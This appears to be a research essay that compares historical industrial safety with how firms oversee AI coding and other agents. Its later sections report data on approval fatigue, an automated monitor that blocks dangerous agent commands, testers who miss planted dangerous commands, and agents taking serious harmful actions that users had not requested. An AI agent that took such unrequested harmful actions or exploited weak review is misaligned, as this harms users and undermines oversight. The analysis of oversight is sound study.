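| Train crews, 1901 | 7.35 | 2.21 |

An American who worked on trains for ten years at the 1901 rate had about a 7% chance of dying on the job.

Aldrich traces much of the difference in safety between British and American mines to the coal itself. British coal was deep and expensive, so mines recovered nearly all of it and held up the roof with waste rock. Miners worked close together, which made them easy to supervise, and did little blasting. American coal was plentiful and near the surface. Miners there left pillars of coal to support the roof and worked in separate rooms between them, where they did a lot of blasting and foremen could seldom watch them. Most mines also paid by the ton, so a miner who stopped to prop up the roof lost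 money. This method produced more coal per worker than European methods but killed more miners.

American railways mainly carried freight over long distances. To couple two freight wagons, a worker had to go between them while they moved. Others rode on the wagons to work the brakes, and some fell off or hit overhead obstructions. Because traffic was light and wages were high, the companies tried to save on both equipment and labour. They built their lines poorly and used few signals, which led to many derailments and collisions.

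### Expensive labour and cheap accidents

Aldrich partly blames high wages, because they encouraged American employers to choose machines and methods that produced more per worker. But cheap coal and timber explain much of the gap in mining, and long distances explain much of it on the railways. A summary of Aldrich's book *Safety First* lists technological change, careless working practices and weak liability as the causes of the danger, and does not mention scarce labour.

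Employers had little reason to make these methods safer, because accidents cost them little. An injured worker had to sue for compensation, and courts usually rejected the claim if the worker had accepted the risk or was partly at fault, or if a colleague had caused the injury. Surveys from around 1900 found that only about half of the families of workers killed on the job received anything, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

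A federal law of 1908 limited the defences railways could use in court. Aldrich estimates that a worker's death cost a railway perhaps $200 before the law and $2,000 after it. At the 1901 rate, a railway with 10,000 workers would lose 25 of them a year. If signals costing $20,000 a year could halve these deaths, they would save the railway $2,500 a year in payments for deaths before the law, so it would not install them. After the law, they would save $25,000 a year, so it would install them even though workers are no easier to find.

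Labour scarcity could still have raised injuries indirectly, by leading employers to use more powerful machines. *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, an essay on The Roots of Progress, cites Aldrich's finding that between 1869 and 1927, each additional horsepower per worker was associated with an injury rate up to 3% higher. More powerful machines would raise injuries even if employers took as many precautions as before, so a high accident rate after mechanisation does not prove that employers became less careful.

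Some equipment saved both labour and lives. Air brakes and automatic couplers made freight trains more productive, and railways began to install them after 1888, five years before Congress made them compulsory. Deaths from coupling among American train crews fell from 1.20 per thousand in 1895 to 0.78 in 1901, close to the British figure of 0.74. But deaths from causes other than coupling and braking rose from 2.81 to 4.54 per thousand, so work on the trains was more dangerous overall in 1901 than in 1895.

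### When accidents became expensive

Between 1911 and 1921, most American states introduced workers' compensation, which requires employers to pay for injuries at work whoever is at fault. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, calculate that before these laws, the family of a worker who died could expect about half a year's earnings on average. Afterwards, the payment was worth about two to eight years' earnings in most states.

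Large firms responded by fitting guards to machines, setting up safety departments and looking for hidden dangers. In the steel industry, deaths fell from 0.40 per million hours worked in 1910–13 to 0.13 in 1937–39. Small firms improved less, and Aldrich points out that they paid essentially the same insurance premium whatever their accident record.

Other changes also helped, including lower staff turnover and electric lighting. The Roots of Progress reports Aldrich's estimate that better safety technology and practices alone cut injury rates by 3.7% a year between 1926 and 1945, or about half over the period. American labour was still expensive by international standards, so expensive labour need not make work dangerous if accidents are expensive too.

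Studies of workers' compensation laws give mixed results. The economist James Chelius compared 26 states between 1900 and 1940 and found that deaths from machinery fell where states introduced these laws. Fishback and Kantor report that a later analysis of the same data sometimes found a smaller effect that was indistinguishable from zero.

Fishback compared 23 coal-mining states between 1903 and 1930 and found that workers' compensation was associated with a 28% higher death rate in coal mining, after allowing for safety regulations, coal prices, cutting machines and strikes. Another economist, using a slightly different sample, put the increase at 19%. Better reporting could explain part of the increase.

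Fishback and Kantor suggest that miners took more risks because they could now count on compensation. For example, a miner paid by the ton might finish loading a car before propping up the roof. To prevent this, the employer would have needed supervisors to check each room constantly. A factory foreman could probably meet sixty workers in two hours, but a mine foreman needed a whole day to visit that many.

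A rough calculation shows why mine owners might have preferred paying for accidents to hiring more foremen. Suppose an extra foreman cost $1,000 a year and visited sixty miners a day, or about $17 a year per miner. Under New Jersey's 1911 law, the death benefit for an average earner was worth $1,840. If four miners in a thousand died each year, death claims at that rate would come to about $7 per miner. Even if the foreman prevented every death, the mine would lose money unless the foreman also prevented many lesser injuries.

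In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues studied how mines respond to a nearby disaster, which makes future accidents more costly for them. In the second year after a disaster, accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18–80% and productivity fell by 11%. There was also some evidence that mines employed more managers. The researchers estimate that the lost productivity cost about 2.5 times what the safety improvement was worth.

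### The threshing machine

British farmers began using threshing machines in the 1790s, and many bought them because the wars with France had left them short of men. Parliament did not require safety guards on the machines until 1878.

The danger was easy to see. Workers fed the corn into a drum with revolving beaters, and some stood next to its mouth. In a Lords debate on the 1878 bill, recorded in Hansard, a speaker warned that workers often kicked the corn towards the beaters and that the machine could drag them in. In 1856, The Bury & Norwich Post reported that a 63-year-old woman had fallen while feeding a thresher in Suffolk and the machine had torn off her arm. The newspaper also reported that a jury hoped the owner of another machine would cover its spindle.

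A bill of 1873 would have fined owners £10 for using a steam thresher without a fence around the drum. According to Hansard, the Earl of Morley, who introduced the bill in the Lords, said unfenced machines had caused 12 accidents to women and children the previous year. A device that fed in the corn automatically would have given the best protection, but it cost about £20 per machine.

Labour scarcity helps explain why farmers bought threshers, but not why they left them unguarded for so long. Farm workers were plentiful for decades after the soldiers and sailors came home in 1815, and farmers still did not fit guards. A better explanation is that the farmer paid for the guard, while the worker suffered most of the loss from an injury. Britain did not introduce workers' compensation until 1897.

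Machines that created work instead of replacing workers could also be dangerous. Voth and colleagues class chaff-cutters among these machines, and in 1893, according to Hansard, an MP complained that steam-powered chaff-cutters caused many more accidents than threshers. By then threshers had compulsory guards and chaff-cutters did not, which may explain the difference.

### Minimum wages and injuries

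A minimum wage rise makes labour more expensive without first increasing demand for what a firm sells. Davies, Park and Stansbury (2024) use this to study how employers respond to higher labour costs in *Minimum Wages and Workplace Injuries*. They analysed over 13 million workers' compensation claims from California between 2000 and 2019, when several cities raised their minimum wage above the state's.

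A minimum wage increase affects cooks far more than accountants, so Davies and colleagues measured each occupation's exposure by the share of its workers earning less than 1.3 times the local minimum. They then estimated, for instance, whether injuries among San Francisco's cooks rose more than expected, given the injuries among cooks in other Californian cities and among better-paid workers in San Francisco.

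Injuries rose, although the estimated size of the effect changed between versions of the paper. The later figures come from the March 2026 version (Davies, Park and Stansbury, 2026) and the Upjohn Institute's summary of it, *Higher minimum wages bring an unexpected cost* (2026).

| Effect of a 10% increase in the minimum wage | December 2024 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate, if all workers are exposed | +11% | +7.2% |
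| Average wage, if all workers are exposed | +8% | About +3% (implied) |
| Rise in injuries for each 1% rise in wages | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Extra injuries per 1,000 low-wage workers per year | 3 | About 2 |

The later version estimates that the additional injuries offset only 19% of the benefit of higher pay, so that workers still gain overall. Several checks in the earlier version support the link between minimum wage increases and injuries. Injuries did not rise before the minimum wage did, and better-paid occupations were not affected. The increase in injuries also faded over about four years, at a similar rate to the increase in wages.

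Employers seem to have responded mainly by making people work faster. Repetitive strain injuries, such as carpal tunnel syndrome, rose by 21% in the earlier version, almost twice as much as injuries overall, although the difference was not statistically significant. Injured workers had been in their jobs slightly longer than before, which suggests that employers did not mainly cut training, since that should have raised the share of new workers among the injured.

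Employers may also have spent less on safety. One-off accidents increased too, but Davies and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was haste, poor maintenance or missing protective equipment. They note that a recent study by Liu and colleagues found direct evidence that employers cut safety spending after states raised their minimum wages.

LaFiandra and Schwab (2023), in *A higher minimum wage promotes workplace safety*, found that restaurants, which employ many minimum-wage workers, became safer when the minimum wage rose. They compared US states that raised it at different times between 1992 and 2016. They measured accidents by counting the inspections that OSHA, the federal safety regulator, must carry out when an accident kills a worker or puts at least two in hospital. For each 1% rise in the minimum wage, the rate of these inspections fell by between 0.73% and 1.45%.

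Routine inspections also found fewer violations, and many of these were the employer's responsibility, such as expired fire extinguishers. LaFiandra and Schwab suggest several reasons. Higher pay reduces turnover, so fewer workers are new to the job. Restaurants that are close to failing may neglect safety, and a higher minimum wage forces some of them to close. Injuries also cost large employers more, because workers' compensation replaces about two-thirds of lost pay and these employers' premiums depend on their claims.

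The Californian evidence is stronger. Serious restaurant accidents are so rare that a state with 200,000 restaurant workers would average less than one of these inspections a year, and nearly 80% of the yearly state figures in the restaurant study were zero. The states that raised their minimum wage may also have been getting safer for other reasons, whereas Davies and colleagues compared occupations within the same city. Both results could be correct, since faster work might cause more strains while lower turnover prevents some deaths. But Davies and colleagues also found an increase in injuries that led to disability.

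Neither study measures what happens when an employer cannot fill its posts. A higher minimum wage tends to keep workers in their jobs, whereas a shortage makes it easier for them to leave for better ones. When they leave, employers have more new workers to train, and new workers have more accidents. The Roots of Progress mentions a steel company where employees in their first thirty days had accidents at twelve times the company's average rate.

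### Mines when metal prices rise

High demand for a firm's product can also give the firm a reason to spend less time on safety. When the price of copper rises, each hour a miner spends on training costs the mine more in lost output, even if the mine can hire as many people as it wants. But the mine also earns more, so it can afford better equipment.

In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested which effect is larger using quarterly records from US metal mines between 1983 and 2015. They matched each mine to the world price of its metal, which no single American mine can influence. After a 1% price increase, total working hours at a mine rose by 0.33% and injuries per full-time worker by 0.15%. A 20% price increase would therefore lead to nearly 3% more injuries per worker.

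Mines also complied less with safety rules when prices rose. Routine inspections, which take place whether or not a mine has had an accident, found 0.13% more violations for each 1% increase in price. Violations that inspectors blamed on serious employer negligence rose by about 0.05%, so miners' haste was not the only cause.

Injuries from machinery and falls increased, as well as those from over-exertion, so Charles and colleagues infer that mines neglected training and maintenance, which they did not measure directly. New hires explain only part of the increase. For each 1% rise in price, injuries rose by about 0.14% among miners with less than three years in the industry and by about 0.06% among more experienced miners.

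Charles and colleagues studied companies with mines for different metals to separate the effect of money from the effect of busier production. If a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine, a rise in the silver price gives it more money to spend on both, but does not make an hour of work in the gold mine more valuable. Injuries at a mine fell by about 0.02% when the price of the metals from the company's other mines rose by 1%. Extra money therefore improves safety, but when a mine's own metal becomes more valuable, the pressure to produce outweighs this effect.

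A labour shortage might be worse for safety than high demand. Both make each worker's time more valuable, but a shortage can also reduce a firm's income, as it did for the French firms that struggled to hire. Such a firm would have less time and money for safety. It would also produce less, which could prevent some accidents. The mining study does not resolve this, because Charles and colleagues could not separate any shortage of workers from high demand.

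### Booms, recessions and unreported injuries

Injury rates also tend to rise and fall with the economy. LaFiandra and Schwab cite three studies that found lower rates during recessions. Aldrich finds that safety got worse in booms, when factories and mines ran at full capacity and more workers changed jobs.

The Second World War brought both high demand and a shortage of workers. In American manufacturing, the injury rate rose from 14.9 per million hours worked in 1939 to 18.6 in 1945, then fell to 14.7 by 1950. In coal mining, however, the rate fell from 69.5 in 1939 to 60.7 in 1945 and 53.3 in 1950, so the wartime shortage did not make every industry more dangerous.

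Some of the difference in recorded injuries between booms and recessions may come from reporting, because workers who fear for their jobs may hide an injury. Suppose 100 workers are hurt in a boom year and 100 in a recession year, but 80 report it in the boom and only 60 in the recession. Recorded injuries fall by a quarter, although work is no safer.

Researchers can partly test for reporting effects by looking at injuries that are hard to hide. Charles and colleagues found that severe injuries, including deaths, also became more common when metal prices rose, so reporting does not fully explain their result.

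Injury counts also depend on the records used. Davies and colleagues found about 40% more injuries in California's workers' compensation claims for 2018 than in employers' reports to OSHA. Even the claims could be misleading if a higher minimum wage changed workers' willingness to report injuries. Davies and colleagues think it would more likely make workers report fewer injuries, for fear of losing their jobs. If so, the true increase in injuries would be larger than their estimate.

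### How far the analogy carries over

Coal mining is the closest parallel to the oversight of AI agents. A mine owner could not make a roof permanently safe, because conditions changed as the miner dug, so safety depended on constant attention. Reviewing an agent's output also takes constant attention, while a limit on its access is more like a machine guard, which keeps working once installed. If firms respond to liability for agents' mistakes as employers did to workers' compensation, they will improve access limits but may still not pay for enough reviewers.

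Evidence that employers speed up work is relevant to the people who review agents' work rather than to the agents, which do not get tired. A reviewer who has to approve twice as many items an hour will probably miss more errors. There is some evidence that overworked staff also put customers at risk. Chakrabarti and colleagues (2017), cited by Davies and colleagues, argue that hygiene violations in Seattle restaurants rose after a minimum wage increase because restaurants cut staff or hours and left servers with more to do.

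Firms may have less reason to prevent an agent's mistakes than to prevent injuries. An injured worker knows about the injury and can claim compensation, and other workers may refuse a dangerous job or ask for more pay. A customer who receives a wrong answer from an agent may never find out that it was wrong. However, a firm can reverse many of an agent's mistakes, but not a serious injury.

An agent's errors are also harder to count than injuries. A broken arm is obvious, but a firm may discover an error only if someone reviews the work. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors a month and reviewers catch 75 of them. If a staff shortage leaves them less time for each item and they catch only 40, the firm will record 35 fewer errors, while the number that reach customers rises from 25 to 60.

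## Surveys, usage records and experiments: how closely people supervise AI agents

Accident records offer only an analogy for how firms will supervise AI agents. Since early 2026, AI companies, survey firms and academics have published data on how people supervise them. The data show how closely people check agents in general, and one experiment shows how reviewers perform after answering many requests. None of the data compare short-staffed firms with others, so they cannot directly test whether staff shortages affect checking.

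### What users of a coding agent do

The most detailed records come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In late 2025, users had to approve each action by default, but they could turn approvals off for a whole session. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses how users' habits changed as they gained experience.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

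Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Users who approve every action have little need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by refusing approval, while users who let it run have to watch it and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users have shifted their attention from harmless steps to the ones that matter.

The figures are also consistent with experienced users simply checking less. The Decoder, a news site about AI, pointed out that they give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They interrupt 9% of turns, and many of those interruptions may not be corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions by all users, 32% supplied a correction or missing technical context. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to carry on alone.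 If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns.

Experienced users may also differ from newer users in more than experience. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to turn off approvals from the beginning, and they may have interrupted the agent more because they gave it harder work.

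Choosing between the two readings would require knowing how many faulty changes each group let through. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff, who intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, which suggests that they intervened less because they had less need to. But Claude, the AI model that runs the agent, also judged which tasks had succeeded, so an error it could not detect would count as a success.

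The longest periods that agents worked without a person also grew. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. It rose smoothly, even when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users' habits changed as well as the agent's abilities. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly.

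Anthropic also sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents that other businesses had built on Claude. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude also made these classifications, and it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true share with a person involved is probably lower. But a firm might review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

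People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. A firm that assigned reviewers where they could prevent the most damage would probably involve them more in complex tasks, although complex tasks are not always risky. Anthropic explains that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Claude Code partly makes up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users therefore don't have to watch constantly, but someone still has to be available to answer.

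### When approval becomes a habit

Later figures make the pessimistic reading more plausible. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests. About half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

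Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the habit of approving requests without reading them "approval fatigue". Users approve 97% of commands, but this doesn't prove that they are careless, because most commands are harmless. When the agent presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of these users may have changed their minds about what they wanted, but they evidently read the plans.

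Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have used "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting. In this mode, a separate AI system checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on these plans.

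Firms that are short of skilled staff should be under pressure to cut safeguards such as approval before each action. Here, fully staffed teams lost that safeguard too, because a supplier changed a default setting. A researcher who saw approvals disappear from a short-staffed firm in late 2026 could easily mistake the effect of the new default for an effect of the staff shortage.

The change also shifts work to the review of finished code. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Engineers at Adobe and Nuro still review the finished changes. If a team produces 25% more changes with the same reviewers and hours, the time available for each review falls by a fifth. A team that cannot hire another reviewer would save time on approvals but might check the finished code less carefully.

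### What firms say about oversight

Surveys cover more industries than Claude Code's records do, but they rely on what respondents say about their own firms. In the S&P Global survey, De Lima and colleagues asked 908 respondents at organisations that had invested in AI to divide the past year's projects among four levels of autonomy:

| Level of autonomy | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| AI only provides insights, and people take all actions | 21% |
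| AI recommends actions, and people decide | 31% |
| AI acts under conditions set in advance | 26% |
| AI acts without human intervention | 21% |

The last figure appears as 22% elsewhere in the same report. It covers all kinds of AI, not just agents, and doesn't necessarily mean nobody checks the work. Dayos, for instance, audits a sample of its help-desk agent's password resets afterwards.

Some of the projects aimed at full autonomy are in sensitive areas. About half of the respondents had invested in AI to verify people's identity and control their access, and 29% were aiming for full automation there. Growing trust in AI does not explain this, since the share of respondents who completely trusted AI models from outside suppliers fell from 24% in 2023 to 16% in 2026.

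The consultancy Deloitte, which sells help with AI agents, surveyed 3,235 senior leaders, half of them in IT, across 24 countries in August and September 2025 for *The State of AI in the Enterprise*. Accounting Today's *Many expect to use AI agents* reports that 21% of companies said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents, while 74% planned to deploy agents within two years.

This is weaker support for the timing claim than it appears, because only 23% of the companies were already using agents to at least a moderate extent. Most of those without mature governance may have had few agents to govern. The two figures don't show how many of the 23% had mature governance, which could be almost all of them or none. Companies that planned to deploy agents within two years also had time to prepare.

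"Mature" is also a matter of opinion. A company with a long policy document and no reviewers might call its governance mature, while a company whose engineers approve every change might not, because nobody has written the rules down.

Programmers describe closer supervision. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The share using agents at work had risen to 59%, from 31% a year earlier. But 63% rarely or never let agents complete tasks without stepping in themselves, and 60% blocked agents from making unapproved system changes.

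Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, presented this as showing that most organisations limit agents' autonomy. However, the question was about respondents' own workflows, not their employers' rules. In Stack Overflow's chart of the answers, 36% chose "never", with the explanation that they review all output before an agent changes or opens any file. Another 24% chose "rarely", bringing the total to 60%, slightly less than the figure in the text.

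Respondents may also be more careful than programmers in general, or more interested in the subject. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow's larger annual survey is open to anyone and is not a random sample. The April survey may have the same weakness.

The survey and the records from Claude Code can be reconciled, because a programmer who clicks "approve" fifty times an hour can truthfully say that an agent never changes a file without permission. The survey measures whether a person had the chance to object but, given Anthropic's 97% figure, that person may not have read the request.

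A study by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), examined 86 agent systems in use across 26 fields. Of these, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Agents outside programming also seem to depend heavily on human time.

Agents with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes another test, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. On 1,000 tasks, the second system would need 96 fewer reviews, which would save 24 hours if each takes 15 minutes. A firm with few reviewers should therefore compare agents by the review they need as well as by their accuracy.

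### Which safeguards firms lack

The surveys give only a rough idea of which safeguards are missing. Deloitte's 21% figure comes from a single answer covering all safeguards. In Stack Overflow's survey, up to 40% of respondents may have no block on unapproved system changes. Respondents were also generally more likely to want tools for monitoring agents than to have used them, so they may lack useful logs.

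In a survey by De Lima and colleagues, 59% of respondents said that a shortage of people in machine learning and AI development had a moderate or severe effect on their AI projects. The figure was 58% for software engineering and 57% for data management and governance. Severe effects were most common for cybersecurity, at 23%. Firms need people with these skills to build agents, but also to test them, limit their access and investigate their mistakes.

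### Experiments on reviewers under load

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment on how well people spot a dangerous request. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automatic check in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

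The automatic check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the check missed. Having a tester review every command as well would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The share of dangerous commands that the testers refused also fell as requests accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing what happens when a firm has too few reviewers.

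Suppose two reviewers each handle 40 requests in a session, then one leaves and the other has to handle all 80. Assume, for simplicity, that a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands among the first 50 requests in a session and 5% after that. The share of dangerous commands caught falls from 17% to 12.5%. Losing a reviewer makes checking worse, but 83% of dangerous commands were already getting through when the team was fully staffed.

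The result has some weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an engineer at a firm would. Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous request appeared at a random point. If the timing depended on how fast people worked, those who had already answered 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. Anthropic also published the experiment to justify a change to its own product.

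Anthropic's evidence from real use is less persuasive. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

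Approving a command is also quicker and more repetitive than reviewing an insurance claim or a contract, so a reviewer who reads a whole document may do much better than 13.6%. But people outside programming also rely too much on machines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews cross-checked less when they had an automated aid, and a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) bases its advice about time pressure on an experiment with pathology experts by Rosbach and colleagues (2024), but cautions that the experiment did not involve software review.

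Reviewers can also miss errors because they don't look for them. In Lijo's experiment, AI reviewers skipped checking the source in 29 of 40 reviews when the instructions understated the error rate, but in none of 40 when the instructions were accurate. Whenever a reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Skipping checks saved 21 minutes per draft but added an average of 135 minutes later. If people behave similarly, a firm short of time would gain more from making sure reviewers open the source than from training them to spot errors.

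*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal when AI output stays above what reviewers can handle. It assumes that reviewers or their employers are held responsible for the errors they detect, that review capacity grows slowly and that people can easily produce more output. Suppose 600 documents arrive each day and four reviewers can each read 100 properly. If the firm allows no backlog, each document gets at most two-thirds of the time it needs. The paper's claim is a prediction, not an experimental result, but the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it.

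### When an AI agent has a job title

Reviewers may also check less because they feel less responsible. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. In January 2026, the researchers gave managers from this group 20 minutes to review five job descriptions or budget documents with planted errors. They analysed the results for 813 managers.

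All managers in the same field reviewed the same documents. Some read that the author was an AI tool they used, others that it was ALEX-3, an AI employee they supervised, and the rest that it was Alex, a human employee. The researchers scored each review by combining the share of errors the manager found with the share of flagged passages that were errors, with 1 as a perfect score.

On average, the label made no detectable difference. But among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts, the "AI employee" label had a clear effect:

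| Managers at organisations with AI agents on their charts | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another review | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score fell by about 16%. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors. The human label did not have the same effect, so managers were not simply trusting a subordinate. Wiles says in an interview with Dunham (2026), *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that managers seem to stop seeing the work as their job and pass it on to someone else.

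This finding needs some caution because it comes from only part of the sample. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at organisations with AI agents on their organisation charts, there were only about 60 managers for each label. These organisations were more often large and in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues checked whether firm size, industry or managers' own use of AI explained the result and found no evidence that they did.

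The "AI employee" label produced about 22 more requests for review per 100 managers, which could be more of a problem for a firm that is short of staff. A firm with spare reviewers might use the requests to catch what the managers missed, but a firm without any would either build up a backlog or ignore them. A second review is the safeguard firms are most likely to drop first when skilled time is scarce.

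Managers also requested far fewer reviews when asking could lose them money. When an additional review was free, 98% of those with the "AI tool" label requested one. In another version, managers gained money if they asked after finding less than half of the errors but lost money if they asked after finding most of them, and only 45% requested a review. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of charging for review, because managers could also gain money by asking. But it suggests that demand for review can fall sharply when asking has a downside, as it does when every reviewer is busy.

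All the managers had the same 20 minutes, so the experiment cannot show whether less time would have made them miss more errors.

### Why these studies cannot isolate a shortage

The S&P Global survey comes closest to allowing a comparison between firms that are short of staff and those that are not. It covered both skills shortages and the autonomy of AI projects, but De Lima and colleagues report the two separately. They could compare the share of projects without human intervention at organisations with severe shortages and at those with none, but this would not show whether shortages caused any difference or whether people checked the work afterwards.

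The survey's answer options suggest that skill shortages may instead hold projects back. The survey defines a severe shortage as one that can derail a project entirely, and a moderate one as leading to delays, a change of scope or reduced value. Delays fit the view that firms wait when they cannot find skilled people. But a "change of scope" could mean either that a firm dropped a risky use or that it kept the agent without the review.

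The German study of unfilled vacancies links shortages to the adoption of AI but does not cover how closely people check its work. Usage records could fill that gap if a researcher matched them to staffing records. For example, when an engineer leaves a team and the post stays empty, the researcher could compare the remaining engineers' approval times, rejected changes and later repairs with those of teams that lost nobody. A fall in approval times alone would not show that checking had weakened, because experienced users also approve more quickly once they have learned which actions are safe.

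### What the law requires

A legal duty could prevent firms from dropping oversight when reviewers become scarce. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It also requires that the people overseeing a system remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out. An agent that ranks job applicants could fall under this duty, but one that matches invoices normally would not.

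These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the AI Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. It attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and guidelines.

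Some other duties already apply. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, for instance, provides for human intervention in certain automated decisions about people. But a firm can satisfy the letter of such a rule with a reviewer who approves everything. *Flow-by-Flow* cites scholars who doubt that the AI Act's oversight requirement can solve this problem for AI that generates text.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists ways to make review more than a formality. Reviewers can reach their own judgement before they see the AI's, and give a reason whether they agree or disagree. Employers can keep workloads low enough for reviewers to think, and audit a sample of approvals.

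Most of these measures take more staff time, which a short-staffed firm lacks. In the earlier insurance example, if reviewers had to judge each claim themselves before seeing the agent's answer, each claim would take them at least 0.4 hours instead of 0.25. Their 200 hours a week would then cover at most 500 claims instead of 800, and the agent would save the insurer no labour on those claims. A strict oversight rule could therefore lead a firm that cannot hire to use agents less, while a loose rule would let it keep using the agent with only nominal review.

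## Case reports: automated work in fields that are short of staff

Individual cases sometimes show why an organisation changed its oversight or what happened next, which surveys and usage records rarely do. The four cases below differ in whether workers were really scarce, what work the organisation handed over, which human safeguard it removed or kept, and who decided.

| Case | Shortage | Work handed over | Human safeguard | Who decided |
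|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening in Sweden | Likely, but its local size is unclear | Scoring X-rays for cancer risk | Second reading dropped for most women, kept for those at highest risk | Researchers, in a trial |
| Aurora's trucks in Texas | Disputed | Driving | Observer in the driver's seat from May 2025, none in the new trucks of 2026 | The truck maker, then Aurora |
| Tesla's robotaxi tests in Houston | Alleged understaffing, cause unclear | Driving | Enough test staff, according to a lawsuit | Tesla |
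| Ford's quality control | No, Ford had cut jobs | Checking designs and parts | Review by experienced engineers, weakened and later restored | Ford's managers |

Only Aurora's and Tesla's vehicles are AI agents in the strict sense, because they drive themselves. The Swedish software scores and marks images, and Ford's camera system alerts a worker, but people act on the output.

A single case can show that something is possible, but these four cannot show how common it is because they are not a random sample. They became public through a trial, a product launch, a lawsuit and a company's announcement. Suppose 1,000 short-staffed firms adopt agents and 50 of them stop reviewing the agents' work. Ten of those 50 have an accident that reaches the news, while five of the other 950 publish an account of their careful oversight. Someone who collected those 15 cases would conclude that two-thirds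 of firms had stopped reviewing, when the true share is 5%. None of the four cases in this section documents the whole path from unfilled vacancies to an AI agent that nobody checks.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden invites women between 40 and 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of each breast, every two years. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the usual procedure at Karolinska University Hospital. Two radiologists read each examination, and the second can see the first's decision. If either flags it, two radiologists discuss whether to call the woman back. Fewer than one woman in a hundred is found to have cancer, so most second readings only confirm that nothing is wrong.

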